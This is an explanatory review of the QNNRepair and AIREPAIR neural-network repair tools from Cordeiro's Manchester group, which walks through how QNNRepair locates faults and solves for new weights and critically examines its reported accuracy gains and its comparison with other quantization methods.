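# QNNRepair and AIREPAIR: Lucas Cordeiro and colleagues on repairing neural networks

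## What is neural network repair, and what did Cordeiro's group want to repair?

Neural network repair means changing a trained neural network so that it correctly handles some inputs it used to get wrong, while still doing what it already did well. The field is young and takes much of its vocabulary from software engineering, where repair means patching a faulty program. Xidan Song, Youcheng Sun, Mustafa A. Mustafa and Lucas C. Cordeiro, computer scientists at the University of Manchester, presented QNNRepair and AIREPAIR at software engineering conferences in 2023. QNNRepair computes new weights for networks that have lost accuracy because they are stored at low precision. AIREPAIR runs existing repair tools on the same network so that a user can compare them.

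### Why there is no faulty line of code

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer consists of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes the numbers x₁ to xₘ that come out of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant called the bias:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + b

The neuron then passes u through an activation function. The most widely used is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns u if u is positive and 0 otherwise: ReLU(u) = max(0, u). In an image classifier, the last layer has one neuron per class, and the network predicts the class whose neuron has the highest output.

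Programmers write the code that does this arithmetic, but a training procedure sets the weights, adjusting them until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. So when a network mistakes one road sign for another, the error usually lies in the combined effect of thousands or millions of weights, not in the code. Most of those weights also contribute to correct predictions on other images, so a change that fixes the one sign can cause errors on others. In *AIREPAIR*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2022) start from the premise that a model's defects "cannot be easily fixed" because its parameters come from training data.

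### Two aims and three families

Repair therefore has two aims, which the same paper sets out: correct the wrong behaviour on failing tests, and do not compromise performance on passing ones. Researchr's *Technical Briefing on Deep Neural Network Repair* (2024), which describes a conference session, gives much the same aims. Song's doctoral thesis, *Automated Verification and Repair of Quantized Neural Networks* (2024), which Cordeiro supervised with Mustafa and Sun as co-supervisors, states them more formally. It starts with a network f and a set of counterexamples, which are inputs on which f violates some required property. The repaired network f′ must give an acceptable output on every counterexample, and on all other inputs f′(x) ≈ f(x). The definition sets no threshold for this approximation, and in practice researchers check it by measuring accuracy on inputs that they did not use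 for the repair.

The four authors sort existing methods into three families. The most familiar is retraining, in which developers add the inputs that the network got wrong, or variations on them, to the training data and train the network further. This suits almost any architecture, but it requires data and computing time and may change every weight in the network.

Direct weight modification keeps the network's architecture and calculates new values for selected weights. Some methods calculate these values with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula about numbers can be true and, if so, finds values that make it true. Another method, Arachne, locates the suspect weights, then searches for better values with a swarm of candidate solutions.

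The third family adds new parts to the network. DeepCorrect, for example, attaches small correction units to the image filters that distortion affects most. PRDNN converts the network into a different architecture, in which any single layer can be repaired by solving a linear program, which means minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

These boundaries are loose. Elsewhere in the thesis, Song counts a fourth family, repair by counterexamples, in which a tool finds a violation, fixes it, checks the network again and repeats. But this category describes where the failing inputs come from more than how the network changes. Song notes, for example, that SpecRepair, one of the methods in this family, repairs networks by retraining them. The three-way division is more useful for understanding QNNRepair, which belongs to the second family.

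### What rounding does to a network

QNNRepair deals with one particular source of error, quantization. A full-precision model stores each weight as a floating-point number, usually in 32 bits. Quantization replaces that number with a small integer q, from which the device recovers an approximate weight r:

r = S(q − Z)

S is the scale, the distance between neighbouring values, and Z is the integer that stands for zero. Rounding r/S + Z to the nearest integer gives q. If S is 0.01 and Z is 0, a weight of 0.374 gives 37.4, which rounds to 37, so the quantized model uses 0.37 instead. An 8-bit integer can take 256 values, so at this scale every weight becomes one of 256 multiples of 0.01.

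Developers accept this loss because of hardware constraints. A 32-bit number takes four bytes and an 8-bit integer takes one, so the weights shrink to a quarter of their size. Integer arithmetic is also typically faster and uses less energy, and some cheap processors support only integer arithmetic. This matters for phones, drones, wearable heart monitors and driver-assistance systems, all of which Song lists as uses.

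An error of 0.004 in one weight is harmless on most inputs, but it can change the prediction when two classes are nearly tied. For example, a classifier might have two inputs, both equal to 1, with weights of 0.374 and 0.374 for class A and 0.376 and 0.371 for class B. At full precision, A scores 0.748 and B scores 0.747, so the classifier predicts A. After rounding to steps of 0.01, A scores 0.37 + 0.37 = 0.74 and B scores 0.38 + 0.37 = 0.75, so it predicts B.

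Rounding can also break a safety limit. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, use a tiny network that computes

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

and whose output must never fall below 2.7. For the input (0.749, 0.498), exact arithmetic gives 0.004 + 2.741 = 2.745, which is safe. With six binary digits after the point, they report 2.6867, which is not. The weights in this example are whole numbers and survive intact. It is the inputs that lose precision, since the only values available are multiples of 1/64. The direction of rounding turns out to matter as well. Cutting both inputs down to the next lower multiple gives 2.6875, close to the published figure, whereas rounding to the nearest multiple gives 0.75 and 0.5 and an output of 2.75, which is safe again.

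This may not happen often in a real network. Song writes in the thesis that fixed-point arithmetic is known to have "little to no impact on the accuracy of the network", and sees the danger in adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an input that cause a wrong answer. But *QNNRepair* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the repair method, targets lost accuracy. It uses an unusual definition of failure, in which a test fails when the full-precision and quantized models give different classes, whichever is right. The goal is therefore to repair the disagreement that rounding introduced, with the original network as the standard even on images it gets wrong.

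### Why repair the network after rounding it?

An older way to limit the damage is quantization-aware training, which imitates the rounding while the network is still learning so that training can find weights that work after rounding. Song and colleagues object that this complicates training and requires the training data and a good deal of time and storage. QNNRepair starts from a network that is already trained and rounded, and it needs only a set of test inputs.

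The paper blurs the line between the two approaches by listing BRECQ, which it describes as a post-training quantization framework, under quantization-aware training. Methods like BRECQ, which adjust a network as they round it, look like closer rivals to repair than training with simulated rounding does.

The thesis adds a practical reason for not retraining the quantized model. TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for running networks on small devices, supports inference (running the network) but not further training, because the conversion leaves out information that training needs. Developers would have to retrain the full-precision model and round it again, and the rounding could introduce new errors. Adding correction units has the same problem. This argument about retraining and rounding is sound, but Song's other argument, that the original model is hard to find, does not favour QNNRepair,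 which also needs the full-precision model as an input.

### From verification to repair

Cordeiro came to neural networks from software verification, the attempt to prove that a program meets its specification. He co-developed ESBMC, a verifier for C programs that uses bounded model checking. ESBMC follows a program up to a fixed number of steps and builds a formula whose solutions correspond to runs that violate the required property. It then passes the formula to an SMT solver. Any solution gives a counterexample, a concrete input that makes the program misbehave. If there is no solution, the property holds up to that number of steps.

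This background explains the group's interest in rounding. In the *NeuroCodeBench* slides, Manino, Menezes and colleagues, including Cordeiro (2023), write that a network is usually viewed as a mathematical function with infinitely precise operations, an assumption they call "very effective, most of the time". A verifier of C code works on the implementation, where every operation has a fixed number of bits.

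The money came largely from EnnCore (End-to-End Conceptual Guarding of Neural Architectures), a project with Cordeiro as principal investigator. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, provided £1.7 million for the project, according to Manino (2023), *A Tale of Two Oracles*. According to UKRI's grant record, *EnnCore*, the project was to let designers specify how a neural system must behave, verify that it does, and protect it against attacks, with trials in cancer diagnosis and energy management. The grant's abstract does not mention repair. EnnCore funded AIREPAIR, while a university fellowship supported Mustafa. QNNRepair had several funders, including EnnCore, an EU project and the electronics company Cal-Comp.

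Two earlier tools led up to the repair work. The first, QNNVerifier (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021), translates a trained network into C code at the precision that the device will use. The user adds "assume" statements to set the range of inputs to consider and "assert" statements to specify what the output must satisfy. A second program narrows the search by working out the range of values that each neuron can take, and ESBMC then looks for a counterexample. Song and colleagues tested only three small to medium-sized networks, but they found no relevant differences in safety between quantization formats. This gives little support to the idea that rounding is a major source of safety violations.

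When QNNVerifier finds a counterexample, the user "must re-train the network or change its representation", and the tool does not help with either.

CEG4N, by Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), tries to prevent the damage from quantization. A genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate solutions, searches for the smallest number of bits for each layer at which the quantized network still agrees with the original on a set of sample inputs. ESBMC then checks whether the two networks assign the same class throughout a region around given inputs. If it finds an input where they differ, CEG4N adds that input to the samples and searches again.

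The guarantee is limited because Matos and colleagues verified agreement only around one chosen input per class. A small network for classifying iris flowers passed the check even though its accuracy fell from 93.33% to 83.33%. The rival method they adapted for comparison reached only 23.33% on the same network. The "up to 72% better accuracy" in their abstract matches this 60-point gap when it is expressed as a share of 83.33%. Every completed run succeeded at the first attempt, so none of them used the return loop. Scale was the main obstacle. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the check finished when only a handful of the 784 pixels could vary, but timed out when all of them could.

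Song's thesis presents the group's tools as a sequence, with QNNVerifier finding faults, QNNRepair correcting them, and AIREPAIR comparing ways of correcting them. In *AIRepair*, a set of slides on Cordeiro's website, Song, Sun and colleagues (2023) describe a tool for integrating and evaluating "existing (and future) repair techniques". The explicit case for following verification with repair comes from Song's thesis, not from Cordeiro himself. Song argues that if a network violates a safety property, repair should bring it into compliance, since full retraining is expensive and does not always remove the fault.

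The plan is sensible, but the first two tools do not yet fit together in that sequence. QNNVerifier produces inputs that violate a specified property, while QNNRepair works from inputs on which two versions of a network disagree. In the published repair experiments, those inputs came from standard image collections, not from the verifier. The tools have also been used on networks of different sizes. The group tested its verifier on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, while the MobileNetV2 network that QNNRepair modifies has 3.5 million parameters.

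## How does QNNRepair choose neurons and compute new weights?

QNNRepair takes a full-precision model, its quantized copy and a repair set of images. It finds the neurons that behave differently in the two models, ranks them by how closely those differences are associated with failing tests, and uses a constraint solver to compute new weights for the highest-ranked ones.

### Finding the neurons that changed

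QNNRepair first runs both models on every image in the repair set. A test passes if the models agree on the image's class and fails if they don't. For each image, the tool also records every neuron's activation status in each model, which is 1 if the neuron's output is positive and 0 otherwise. Song and colleagues call a neuron "activated" on an image when its two statuses differ. This is confusing, because "activated" usually means that a neuron's output is positive.

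The word comes from fault localization in software testing. A tester runs a program on many test cases, records which statements each run executes, and suspects the statements that failing runs execute often and passing runs rarely. QNNRepair replaces statements with neurons, and execution with a change of status. This gives four counts for each neuron. Suppose the repair set has 10 failing and 90 passing tests, and one neuron's status differs on 8 of the failing tests and 5 of the passing ones:

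| | Statuses differ | Statuses are the same |
|---|---|---|
| Failing tests | FD = 8 | FS = 2 |
| Passing tests | PD = 5 | PS = 85 |

An importance metric turns the four counts into a score. Three of the seven that QNNRepair offers are:

Tarantula = [FD / (FD + FS)] / [FD / (FD + FS) + PD / (PD + PS)]

Ochiai = FD / √((FD + PD)(FD + FS))

DStar = FD² / (PD + FS)

For this neuron, Tarantula gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.056) = 0.935, Ochiai gives 8 / √130 = 0.702, and DStar gives 64 / 7 = 9.14 with its adjustable exponent set to 2, a common choice. The other four metrics are Jaccard, Ample, Euclid and Wong3.

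Only the order of the scores within a layer matters, and different metrics can produce different orders. If a second neuron's status differs on one failing test and no passing tests, Tarantula gives it 1, the highest possible score, although it can account for only one failure in ten. Ochiai gives it 0.316 and DStar 0.11, so both put it well below the neuron in the table. Euclid's score, √(FD + PS), depends mostly on PS when passing tests far outnumber failing ones. A neuron whose status never changes therefore gets √90 = 9.49, close to the 9.64 of the neuron in the table. In the last layer of MobileNetV2, Song and colleagues found that all the metrics except Tarantula and Euclid ranked the same four neurons as the most important.

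A high score shows a correlation, but the neuron's own weights may not be at fault. Rounding in earlier layers alters the values that reach a neuron, so its status can flip even if its own weights lost no precision. QNNRepair would still change that neuron's weights, in effect compensating for errors from earlier layers.

The printed algorithm has two errors that anyone implementing the method will have to correct. It sets all the counts to zero and then calculates FS by subtracting FD from zero, which gives −8 in the example instead of 2. It should subtract FD from the number of failing tests. It also passes PD to the DStar formula four times instead of the four different counts. These look like typing errors, since the definitions elsewhere in the paper make the intention clear.

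### Solving for new weights

QNNRepair then takes the highest-ranked neuron. It reads the neuron's weights w₁ to wₘ and, for each image, the values x₁ to xₘ that arrive from the previous layer. It looks for changes δ₁ to δₘ that solve this problem:

Minimise M, subject to

- −M ≤ δᵢ ≤ M for every weight
- (w₁ + δ₁)x₁ + … + (wₘ + δₘ)xₘ > 0 for each image where the neuron is on in the full-precision model and off in the quantized one
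- (w₁ + δ₁)x₁ + … + (wₘ + δₘ)xₘ < 0 for each image where it is off in the full-precision model and on in the quantized one.

M limits the size of every weight change, so minimising it keeps all the weights close to their old values. This problem is linear even though the network is not, because the x values are recorded numbers and only the δ values are unknown. The conference paper gives only the off-to-on case, and Song adds the on-to-off case in the thesis. Both leave the neuron's bias out of the sum.

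Some of these problems have no solution. For example, if the neuron's inputs for one image are exactly twice its inputs for another, the two weighted sums always have the same sign, so no set of weights can switch the neuron on for one image and off for the other.

When Gurobi, a commercial solver, finds a solution, QNNRepair adds the changes to the weights and moves on to the next neuron, up to a limit the user sets. Neurons in the same layer do not feed into each other, so repairing one does not affect the constraints already solved for another.

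Finally, QNNRepair evaluates the repaired model on the validation set. If the result is not good enough, the user tries another metric or a different number of neurons. In one version of the paper, Song and colleagues propose measuring fidelity, the share of images on which the quantized model agrees with the full-precision one. In the thesis, Song uses classification accuracy instead. A repair can raise accuracy but lower fidelity, for example when the repaired model correctly classifies an image that both models used to get wrong.

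Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) had already combined fault localization with small, solver-computed weight changes in *NNrepair*. Youcheng Sun co-authored both that paper and QNNRepair. NNrepair has no second model to show how a neuron should behave, so for a hidden layer it learns which combinations of "on" and "off" neurons go with correct predictions of each class. It then flags the neurons that break the pattern on a misclassified image. In a small example in the paper, changing one weight from −1.5 to −1.9 switches such a neuron off and corrects the prediction. QNNRepair can skip the pattern learning because the full-precision model supplies a reference status for every neuron on every image.

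NNrepair also scores a neuron's incoming connections and adjusts only the most suspicious ones, whereas QNNRepair lets the solver change them all. NNrepair solves a separate problem for each class and then combines the results. NNrepair's gains depended on the fault. Usman and colleagues trained one digit classifier on data that included poisoned images, in which a white square triggers a wrong answer. Repairing its last layer raised accuracy on poisoned images from 10.38% to 55.94% but lowered accuracy on normal images by 3.11 percentage points. When the aim was only to improve accuracy on normal images, the largest gain was 0.20 points.

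### Do the changes survive in 8 bits?

A neuron with two inputs shows the main difficulty with applying this idea to a quantized model. Suppose the scale is 0.1, so that every stored weight must be a multiple of 0.1. The full-precision weights (0.52, −0.49) round to (0.5, −0.5). On the input (1.00, 1.03), the two models compute:

Full precision: 0.52 × 1.00 − 0.49 × 1.03 = 0.0153

Quantized: 0.5 × 1.00 − 0.5 × 1.03 = −0.015

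The neuron is on in one model and off in the other. Adding 0.0075 to both weights repairs it, since 0.5075 × 1.00 − 0.4925 × 1.03 = 0.0002. This is almost the smallest repair possible, as M must be greater than about 0.0074. But 0.5075 and −0.4925 are not multiples of 0.1, and rounding them gives 0.5 and −0.5 again, which undoes the repair.

This would happen with other numbers too. Rounding to the nearest step moves a weight by at most half a step. If the neuron receives the same inputs in both models, restoring the original weights is therefore a valid repair with M at most half a step. A solver that minimises M will find changes no larger than this, and rounding will undo them all, except for exact ties. Larger changes become necessary only when rounding in earlier layers has altered the neuron's inputs.

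Requiring each δᵢ to equal the scale S times a whole number kᵢ avoids this and matches the storage format. According to Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* (LiteRT is the current name of TensorFlow Lite), a stored weight is an integer from −127 to 127 multiplied by a scale. The requirement makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

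It is unclear whether QNNRepair does this. Song and colleagues call the problem a MILP in their conference slides but a linear program (LP) in the paper's algorithm, and the problem as printed has no whole-number unknowns. Solvers handle large LPs efficiently, while MILPs are NP-hard, so no known method solves all of them in a reasonable time. Song and colleagues list this difficulty as a limitation of their tool, but it applies only if some of the unknowns are whole numbers.

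They also don't explain how the new weights return to 8 bits. They used dynamic range quantization, which, according to Google's *Post-training quantization*, turns the weights into integers once, when a developer converts the model. A repair made after that has to write new integers or store the changed weights in some other form. Keeping them as floating-point numbers would preserve the changes, but the repaired neurons would no longer be quantized. It would then be simpler to copy their weights from the full-precision model than to use a solver.

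### What protects the passing tests?

When weights change in whole steps, a repair that fixes one disagreement between the models can create another. In the example, changing the weights to (0.6, −0.5) moves one of them by a single step and gives 0.085 on the input (1.00, 1.03), so the neuron is on, as it should be. On the input (0.9, 1.0), the neuron was off in both models, with sums of −0.022 and −0.05, but the new weights give 0.04 and switch it on. The other repairs that move each weight by no more than one step, (0.5, −0.4) and (0.6, −0.4), also fix the first input but switch the neuron on for the second.

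The printed problem allows this because its constraints cover only the images on which the statuses differ. For the neuron in the table above, those are 13 of the 100 images, including five passing tests. The other 85 passing tests place no limit on the repair. In the abstract, Song and colleagues describe correcting the network on failing tests "while not compromising its performance on passing tests". For most passing tests, only the optimisation's preference for small changes helps to preserve that performance.

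Song makes a stronger claim in the thesis, that the solutions guarantee the right pattern for "all the inputs (both passing and failing)". The same sentence appears in the paper by Usman and colleagues, where it is justified because NNrepair adds a constraint for every passing and failing input that it uses. The problem printed in the thesis does not include a constraint for every such input.

Adding the missing constraints would be straightforward, but it can force much larger changes. If the sum for (0.9, 1.0) must stay below zero, the smallest repair in whole steps is (1.1, −1.0), which changes one weight by 0.6, or six steps. If a sum of exactly zero is acceptable, since it also counts as off, (1.0, −0.9) works, with a change of 0.5. Both changes are more than 60 times as large as the one that was enough before rounding. This example is harsher than a typical case, because a real neuron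 may have hundreds of incoming weights and the solver can combine small steps in many of them. Still, an extra constraint never makes the smallest repair smaller, and it can make it larger or rule out a repair altogether.

### What a solution guarantees

A solution guarantees that the neuron has the right sign on the images listed in the constraints, provided that the earlier layers stay the same and storing the new weights doesn't change them. The network may still misclassify those images, because its prediction also depends on later layers.

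There is no guarantee for other images, and minimising M makes failure more likely by leaving almost no margin. The weights (0.5075, −0.4925) bring the sum for (1.00, 1.03) to 0.0002. If the second value rises from 1.03 to 1.031, the sum falls to −0.0003 and the neuron turns off again, while the full-precision neuron stays on at 0.0148. Requiring sums to exceed zero by a set margin would help. Gurobi needs some margin anyway because it cannot handle a strict "greater than", but Song and colleagues do not give one.

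The constraints also do not account for how large the neuron's output is. On the input (2, 1), the full-precision neuron gives 0.55 and the quantized one gives 0.5. With the weights (1.1, −1.0), the output is 1.2. The status is 1 in all three cases, but the next layer now receives more than twice the full-precision value.

Size matters most in the output layer, where the highest score decides the class. In the earlier example, rounding switched the classifier from class A to class B, but both scores stayed positive, so neither neuron's status changed. The image counts as a failing test, but it adds nothing to either neuron's FD count and doesn't constrain the repair. QNNRepair may also repair an output neuron whose score has dropped just below zero, even when another class scores so much higher that the drop doesn't affect the prediction.

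When Usman and colleagues repair the last layer in NNrepair, they require the correct class to score higher than every other class on each input used for the repair. QNNRepair does not impose this condition, but it could, with the full-precision model's prediction in place of the correct class. The omission affects a large part of the experiments, because Song and colleagues repaired the output layer in all five of their networks, and in MobileNetV2 they repaired no other layer.

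## How much accuracy did QNNRepair recover, and did the repair cause the gain?

Song and colleagues tested QNNRepair on five image classifiers. Four were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. The team designed two of these for comparison, Conv3 and Conv5, which are small networks with three and five convolutional layers. The other two, VGGNet and ResNet-18, follow well-known architectures. The fifth, MobileNetV2, came pre-trained from the Keras library and sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

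TensorFlow Lite rounded the weights of all five to 8 bits. The team then repaired only dense layers at the end of each network, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The best results were:

| Network | Full precision | Quantized | Best repair | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv3 | 66.48% | 66.20% | 66.46% | +0.26 |
| Conv5 | 72.90% | 72.64% | 72.58% | −0.06 |
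| VGGNet | 78.67% | 78.57% | 79.29% | +0.72 |
| ResNet-18 | 79.32% | 79.16% | 79.20% | +0.04 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.80% | 65.86% | 70.77% | +4.91 |

The CIFAR-10 validation set has 10,000 images, so one image is 0.01 percentage points. After rounding, each of the four CIFAR-10 networks got only 10 to 28 fewer images right, which left very little to repair. The best repair of each network added 26 correct answers on Conv3, 72 on VGGNet and 4 on ResNet-18, but lost 6 on Conv5. Song nevertheless writes in the thesis that the tool "can successfully repair all the benchmarks".

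These results are also best cases. The team varied the layer, the number of neurons and the importance metric, and reported the best of the seven metrics each time. For VGGNet this makes 73 combinations, and the team used the same validation images to choose the best one and to score it. Testing it on a third set of images would have shown how much of the gain was luck. Without that test, a gain of 4 images is no evidence that the repair worked, and a gain of 26 is weak evidence. VGGNet's results were also erratic. Repairing one neuron in its output layer gave 79.29% accuracy, repairing five gave 69.04%, and repairing all ten gave 74.49%.

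### Ranked neurons against random ones

QNNRepair's central idea is that fault localization finds the neurons worth repairing. To test this, Song and colleagues also repaired randomly chosen neurons and averaged the accuracy over ten draws.

| Network and layer | Number of neurons | Ranked | Random | No repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, output | 10 | 70.77% | 70.75% | 65.86% |
| MobileNetV2, output | 100 | 70.00% | 70.46% | 65.86% |
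| VGGNet, output | 1 | 79.29% | 78.94% | 78.57% |
| Conv3, second-last | 30 | 59.50% | 32.42% | 66.20% |

The ranking made no useful difference on MobileNetV2, the only network with a substantial loss to recover. On Conv3, both choices of neurons left the network worse than no repair, but the ranking limited the damage, and the large gap between the two shows that the choice can matter a great deal.

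The comparison also favours the ranking, because it sets the best result from seven metrics against the average of ten random selections. In a separate experiment on MobileNetV2, Song and colleagues tested each metric individually, repairing 100 neurons with sets of 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 images. The metrics beat random selection in 14 of the 28 comparisons. All seven did so with 1,000 images, but none did with 100. The MobileNetV2 results therefore do not support the paper's conclusion that repair guided by the metrics "is more accurate than repairing randomly selected neurons".

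Euclid had the highest score of the seven in all of these MobileNetV2 tests. This is odd because Euclid ranks neurons highly when their status never changes. The solver has nothing to correct in such neurons and leaves their weights alone, so Euclid may have done well because it led to fewer changes.

### Why would ten random neurons add five points?

Changing ten of MobileNetV2's 1,000 output neurons does not affect the scores of the other 990 classes. The change can therefore correct a wrong prediction only if the image belongs to one of the ten classes or the model had wrongly put it in one of them.

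This limits what a random repair can achieve. The quantized model was wrong on 34.14% of images. For ten classes picked at random, on average 1% of those errors involve images that belong to the classes, and another 1% involve images wrongly assigned to them. Fixing all of these without breaking anything would add only about 0.68 points on average. The reported gain from ten random neurons is 4.89 points, about seven times as much. An average over ten draws can differ from its expected value, but a gap this large would require a few classes to be involved in a huge share of the errors and the random draws to include those classes repeatedly.

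The gain also shrinks as QNNRepair repairs more neurons. With ranked neurons, accuracy was 70.77% after repairing ten, 70.00% after 100 and 68.98% after all 1,000. Extending this trend back to zero suggests that a model with no repaired neurons would have scored about 70.8% in the same test. The size of the repair set hardly mattered. Repairing 100 random neurons gave 70.18% accuracy with ten images, which can cover at most ten of the 1,000 classes, and 69.56% with 1,000 images.

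The most likely explanation is that most of the five points came from a difference between the two measurements, and that the repairs themselves slightly lowered accuracy. Song and colleagues may have tested the repaired model with less rounding than the unrepaired one, which would have raised accuracy without any repair. A quantized network usually rounds both its weights and the values that pass between layers. Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022) found in *SPIQ* that rounding the values between layers causes a significant part of the accuracy loss, most notably in compact networks such as MobileNet.

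The accuracy figures may also come from different sets of images. The paper first describes a validation set of 3,923 images from a reduced version of ImageNet, and later says that the team tested MobileNetV2 on 50,000 images. It does not make clear which set produced which figure. The best result, 70.77%, cannot come from the smaller set, because 2,776 correct answers out of 3,923 is 70.76% and 2,777 is 70.79%. The two figures for the unrepaired models cannot come from the smaller set either if the team rounded in the ordinary way, but they could if the team cut off the extra decimals.

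The team could resolve this by putting the quantized model through the whole procedure without repairing any neurons, then measuring its accuracy on the same images. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports such a control.

### What can the full-precision model teach?

The MobileNetV2 problem concerns measurement, but VGGNet's result raises a question about the method. In many failing tests, the quantized model is right and the full-precision model is wrong. Song's thesis reports 300 failing tests for Conv5. The quantized model alone was wrong on 119, the full-precision model alone was wrong on 93, and both were wrong on the remaining 88 but chose different classes.

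A perfect repair in QNNRepair's sense would therefore correct 119 images and spoil 93, for a net gain of 26, which exactly matches Conv5's accuracy gap. The counts and the published gaps do not quite agree for the other three networks. For example, ResNet-18's counts imply a gap of 29 images, but its published accuracies differ by 16 images.

Song suggests that repair works better when there are fewer failing tests, because the solver then changes less of the network. VGGNet had the fewest failing tests (139) and the largest gain, and Conv5 had the most and got worse. But Conv3 gained more than ResNet-18 despite having more of them, and four networks are too few to establish a trend.

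If the quantized VGGNet copied the full-precision model on every image, it would score 78.67%, a gain of 10 images. The best repair gained 72. The repaired network was therefore right on at least 62 images that the full-precision model got wrong, which copying cannot explain. The repair changed a single output neuron, raising or lowering the score of one class. If VGGNet predicts some class too often or too rarely, shifting that class's score can improve accuracy whether or not rounding caused the imbalance. Changing one output neuron at random also brought the average to 78.94%, above the full-precision model. A lucky adjustment, picked from 73 settings, seems to explain the gain better than recovered precision does.

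### The comparison with SQuant

Song and colleagues state in their abstract that QNNRepair's models have "24% higher accuracy" than those of SQuant, a method that quantizes a network without using any images. The figure comes from MobileNetV2, where QNNRepair reached 70.77% and SQuant 46.09%, a difference of 24.68 percentage points. But the TensorFlow Lite model scored 65.86% before repair, so 19.77 points of the lead already existed and the other 4.91 appeared after repair. On ResNet-18, where SQuant scored 70.70%, the unrepaired model led by 8.46 points and repair added 0.04.

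The comparison therefore mostly measures TensorFlow Lite's quantization against SQuant's. Both work without sample images. Google describes dynamic range quantization, the TensorFlow Lite option the team used, as needing no calibration data. SQuant was designed to improve on plain rounding, so it would be surprising if it lost to plain rounding by almost 20 points.

SQuant's published results are far better. *SQuant* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) reports an average loss of about 0.1 points at 8 bits over five networks. Its ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet, scored 71.47% both before and after quantization. The paper did not test MobileNetV2, but *PowerQuant* (2023) lists SQuant at 71.68% on that network, against 71.80% at full precision. The SQuant figure is 0.91 points higher than the best QNNRepair result.

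Song and colleagues had to modify SQuant's code to run it on MobileNetV2, and they do not state how many bits they used. An error in the modified code or a wrong setting could explain the low score. The PowerQuant method's accuracy on MobileNetV2 drops from 71.81% at 8 bits to 45.84% at 4 bits, so 46.09% looks more like a 4-bit result. Whatever the cause, the "24%" is weak evidence about the effect of repair.

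SQuant was also much faster. It took 1.6 seconds on MobileNetV2 and 0.7 seconds on ResNet-18, while QNNRepair took about 15 hours and 9 hours.

### Solver time and the plan to reach larger models

QNNRepair spends almost all of its time solving for new weights. Song and colleagues timed Gurobi on a VGGNet layer with 512 neurons. It solved 75% of the problems within five minutes each and another 16% within an hour, but found no solution for the remaining 46 neurons (8.98%). They report a total of nine hours for the layer. Even if each of the slower problems took the shortest time in its range, those problems alone would add up to almost 13 hours, so several must have run at once.

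The unsolved cases also affect the ranking. In the experiment that compared the metrics, the team repaired the highest-ranked neurons that the solver could handle, and may therefore have skipped a neuron with a top score.

Song and colleagues list as a limitation that more repair images make Gurobi more likely to fail, which limits the accuracy they can recover. They recommend small repair sets, noting that ten images did slightly better than 1,000 with the Euclid metric (70.73% against 70.70%). But if the gain on MobileNetV2 did not come from the repair, this comparison is not evidence of how many images a repair needs.

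The team plans to encode the problem more efficiently, try other solvers, and extend the tool to larger models such as GPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion. They acknowledge that this would take a lot of computing power. Repairing a million neurons would take two years at VGGNet's average of about 63 seconds per neuron. Repairing a small selection would save most of that time, but this would work only if the ranking reliably identified the right neurons.

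### Other ways to recover the accuracy

At 8 bits, other methods leave little lost accuracy for a repair tool to recover. In *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (2019), Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues reached near-original accuracy on common image networks without retraining. Their method evens out the ranges of weights across layers before rounding, then corrects the systematic shift that rounding causes in the outputs.

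Developers who have the training data can still retrain. Buyuksolak, Okman and Ulkar (2026), in *ShiftQAT*, trained MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18 with simulated rounding for a chip that allows only one power-of-two scale per layer. With 8-bit weights, the networks' accuracy loss on ImageNet matched that of less restricted methods. With 4-bit weights, both networks stayed within 2.9 points of their full-precision accuracy. This training takes many passes through the data, which Song and colleagues wanted to avoid.

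Rounding to 4 bits does more damage and gives a better test of repair. Urban (2026), in *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?*, used a CIFAR-10 network with 20,280 weights. At 8 bits, plain rounding cost it nothing. At 4 bits, accuracy fell from 81.42% to 60.39%, and Urban compared several ways of recovering it:

| Method | Images used | Accuracy at 4 bits |
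|---|---|---|
| Rounding to nearest | none | 60.39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, editing weights as text | none | 77.95% |
| SQuant | none | 79.06% |
| GPTQ | 1,024 | 80.66% |
| AdaRound | 1,024 | 80.71% |

AdaRound and GPTQ are calibrated rounding methods, which use sample images to decide how to round weights. AdaRound learns whether to round each weight up or down, and GPTQ adjusts later weights to compensate for the errors from rounding earlier ones. Urban estimates that AdaRound needs a few minutes on one graphics processor for this network.

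The language model and SQuant rely on a simpler rule. A convolutional layer slides small grids of nine weights, called kernels, across the image. Where the image is smooth, all nine inputs have nearly the same value x, so the error in the kernel's output is approximately

error ≈ s × x × (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₉)

where s is the rounding step and each e is one weight's rounding error, measured in steps. What matters is the sum. In Urban's example, rounding every weight to its nearest value leaves a sum of 1.35 steps. Rounding one borderline weight down instead of up reduces the sum to 0.35, although that weight is now slightly less accurate.

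Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, arrived at this rule without tools, data or any way to run the network. It received the original and rounded weights as text, worked through all 2,200 kernels and changed 1,364 weights, which cost an estimated $13. Urban notes that a short Python program does the same job in milliseconds. The result depended on the instructions. Given only the original weights and no warning about lost accuracy, the model used plain rounding and scored 60.58%. Each figure for a language model comes from a single run.

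Urban did not test QNNRepair, and Song and colleagues did not test AdaRound, GPTQ or any network at 4 bits, so no direct comparison exists. But AdaRound, GPTQ and SQuant have the practical advantage of choosing among the integers that the device can store, so no later rounding can undo their choices. They are also designed to preserve the size of a layer's outputs, whereas QNNRepair constrains only the sign.

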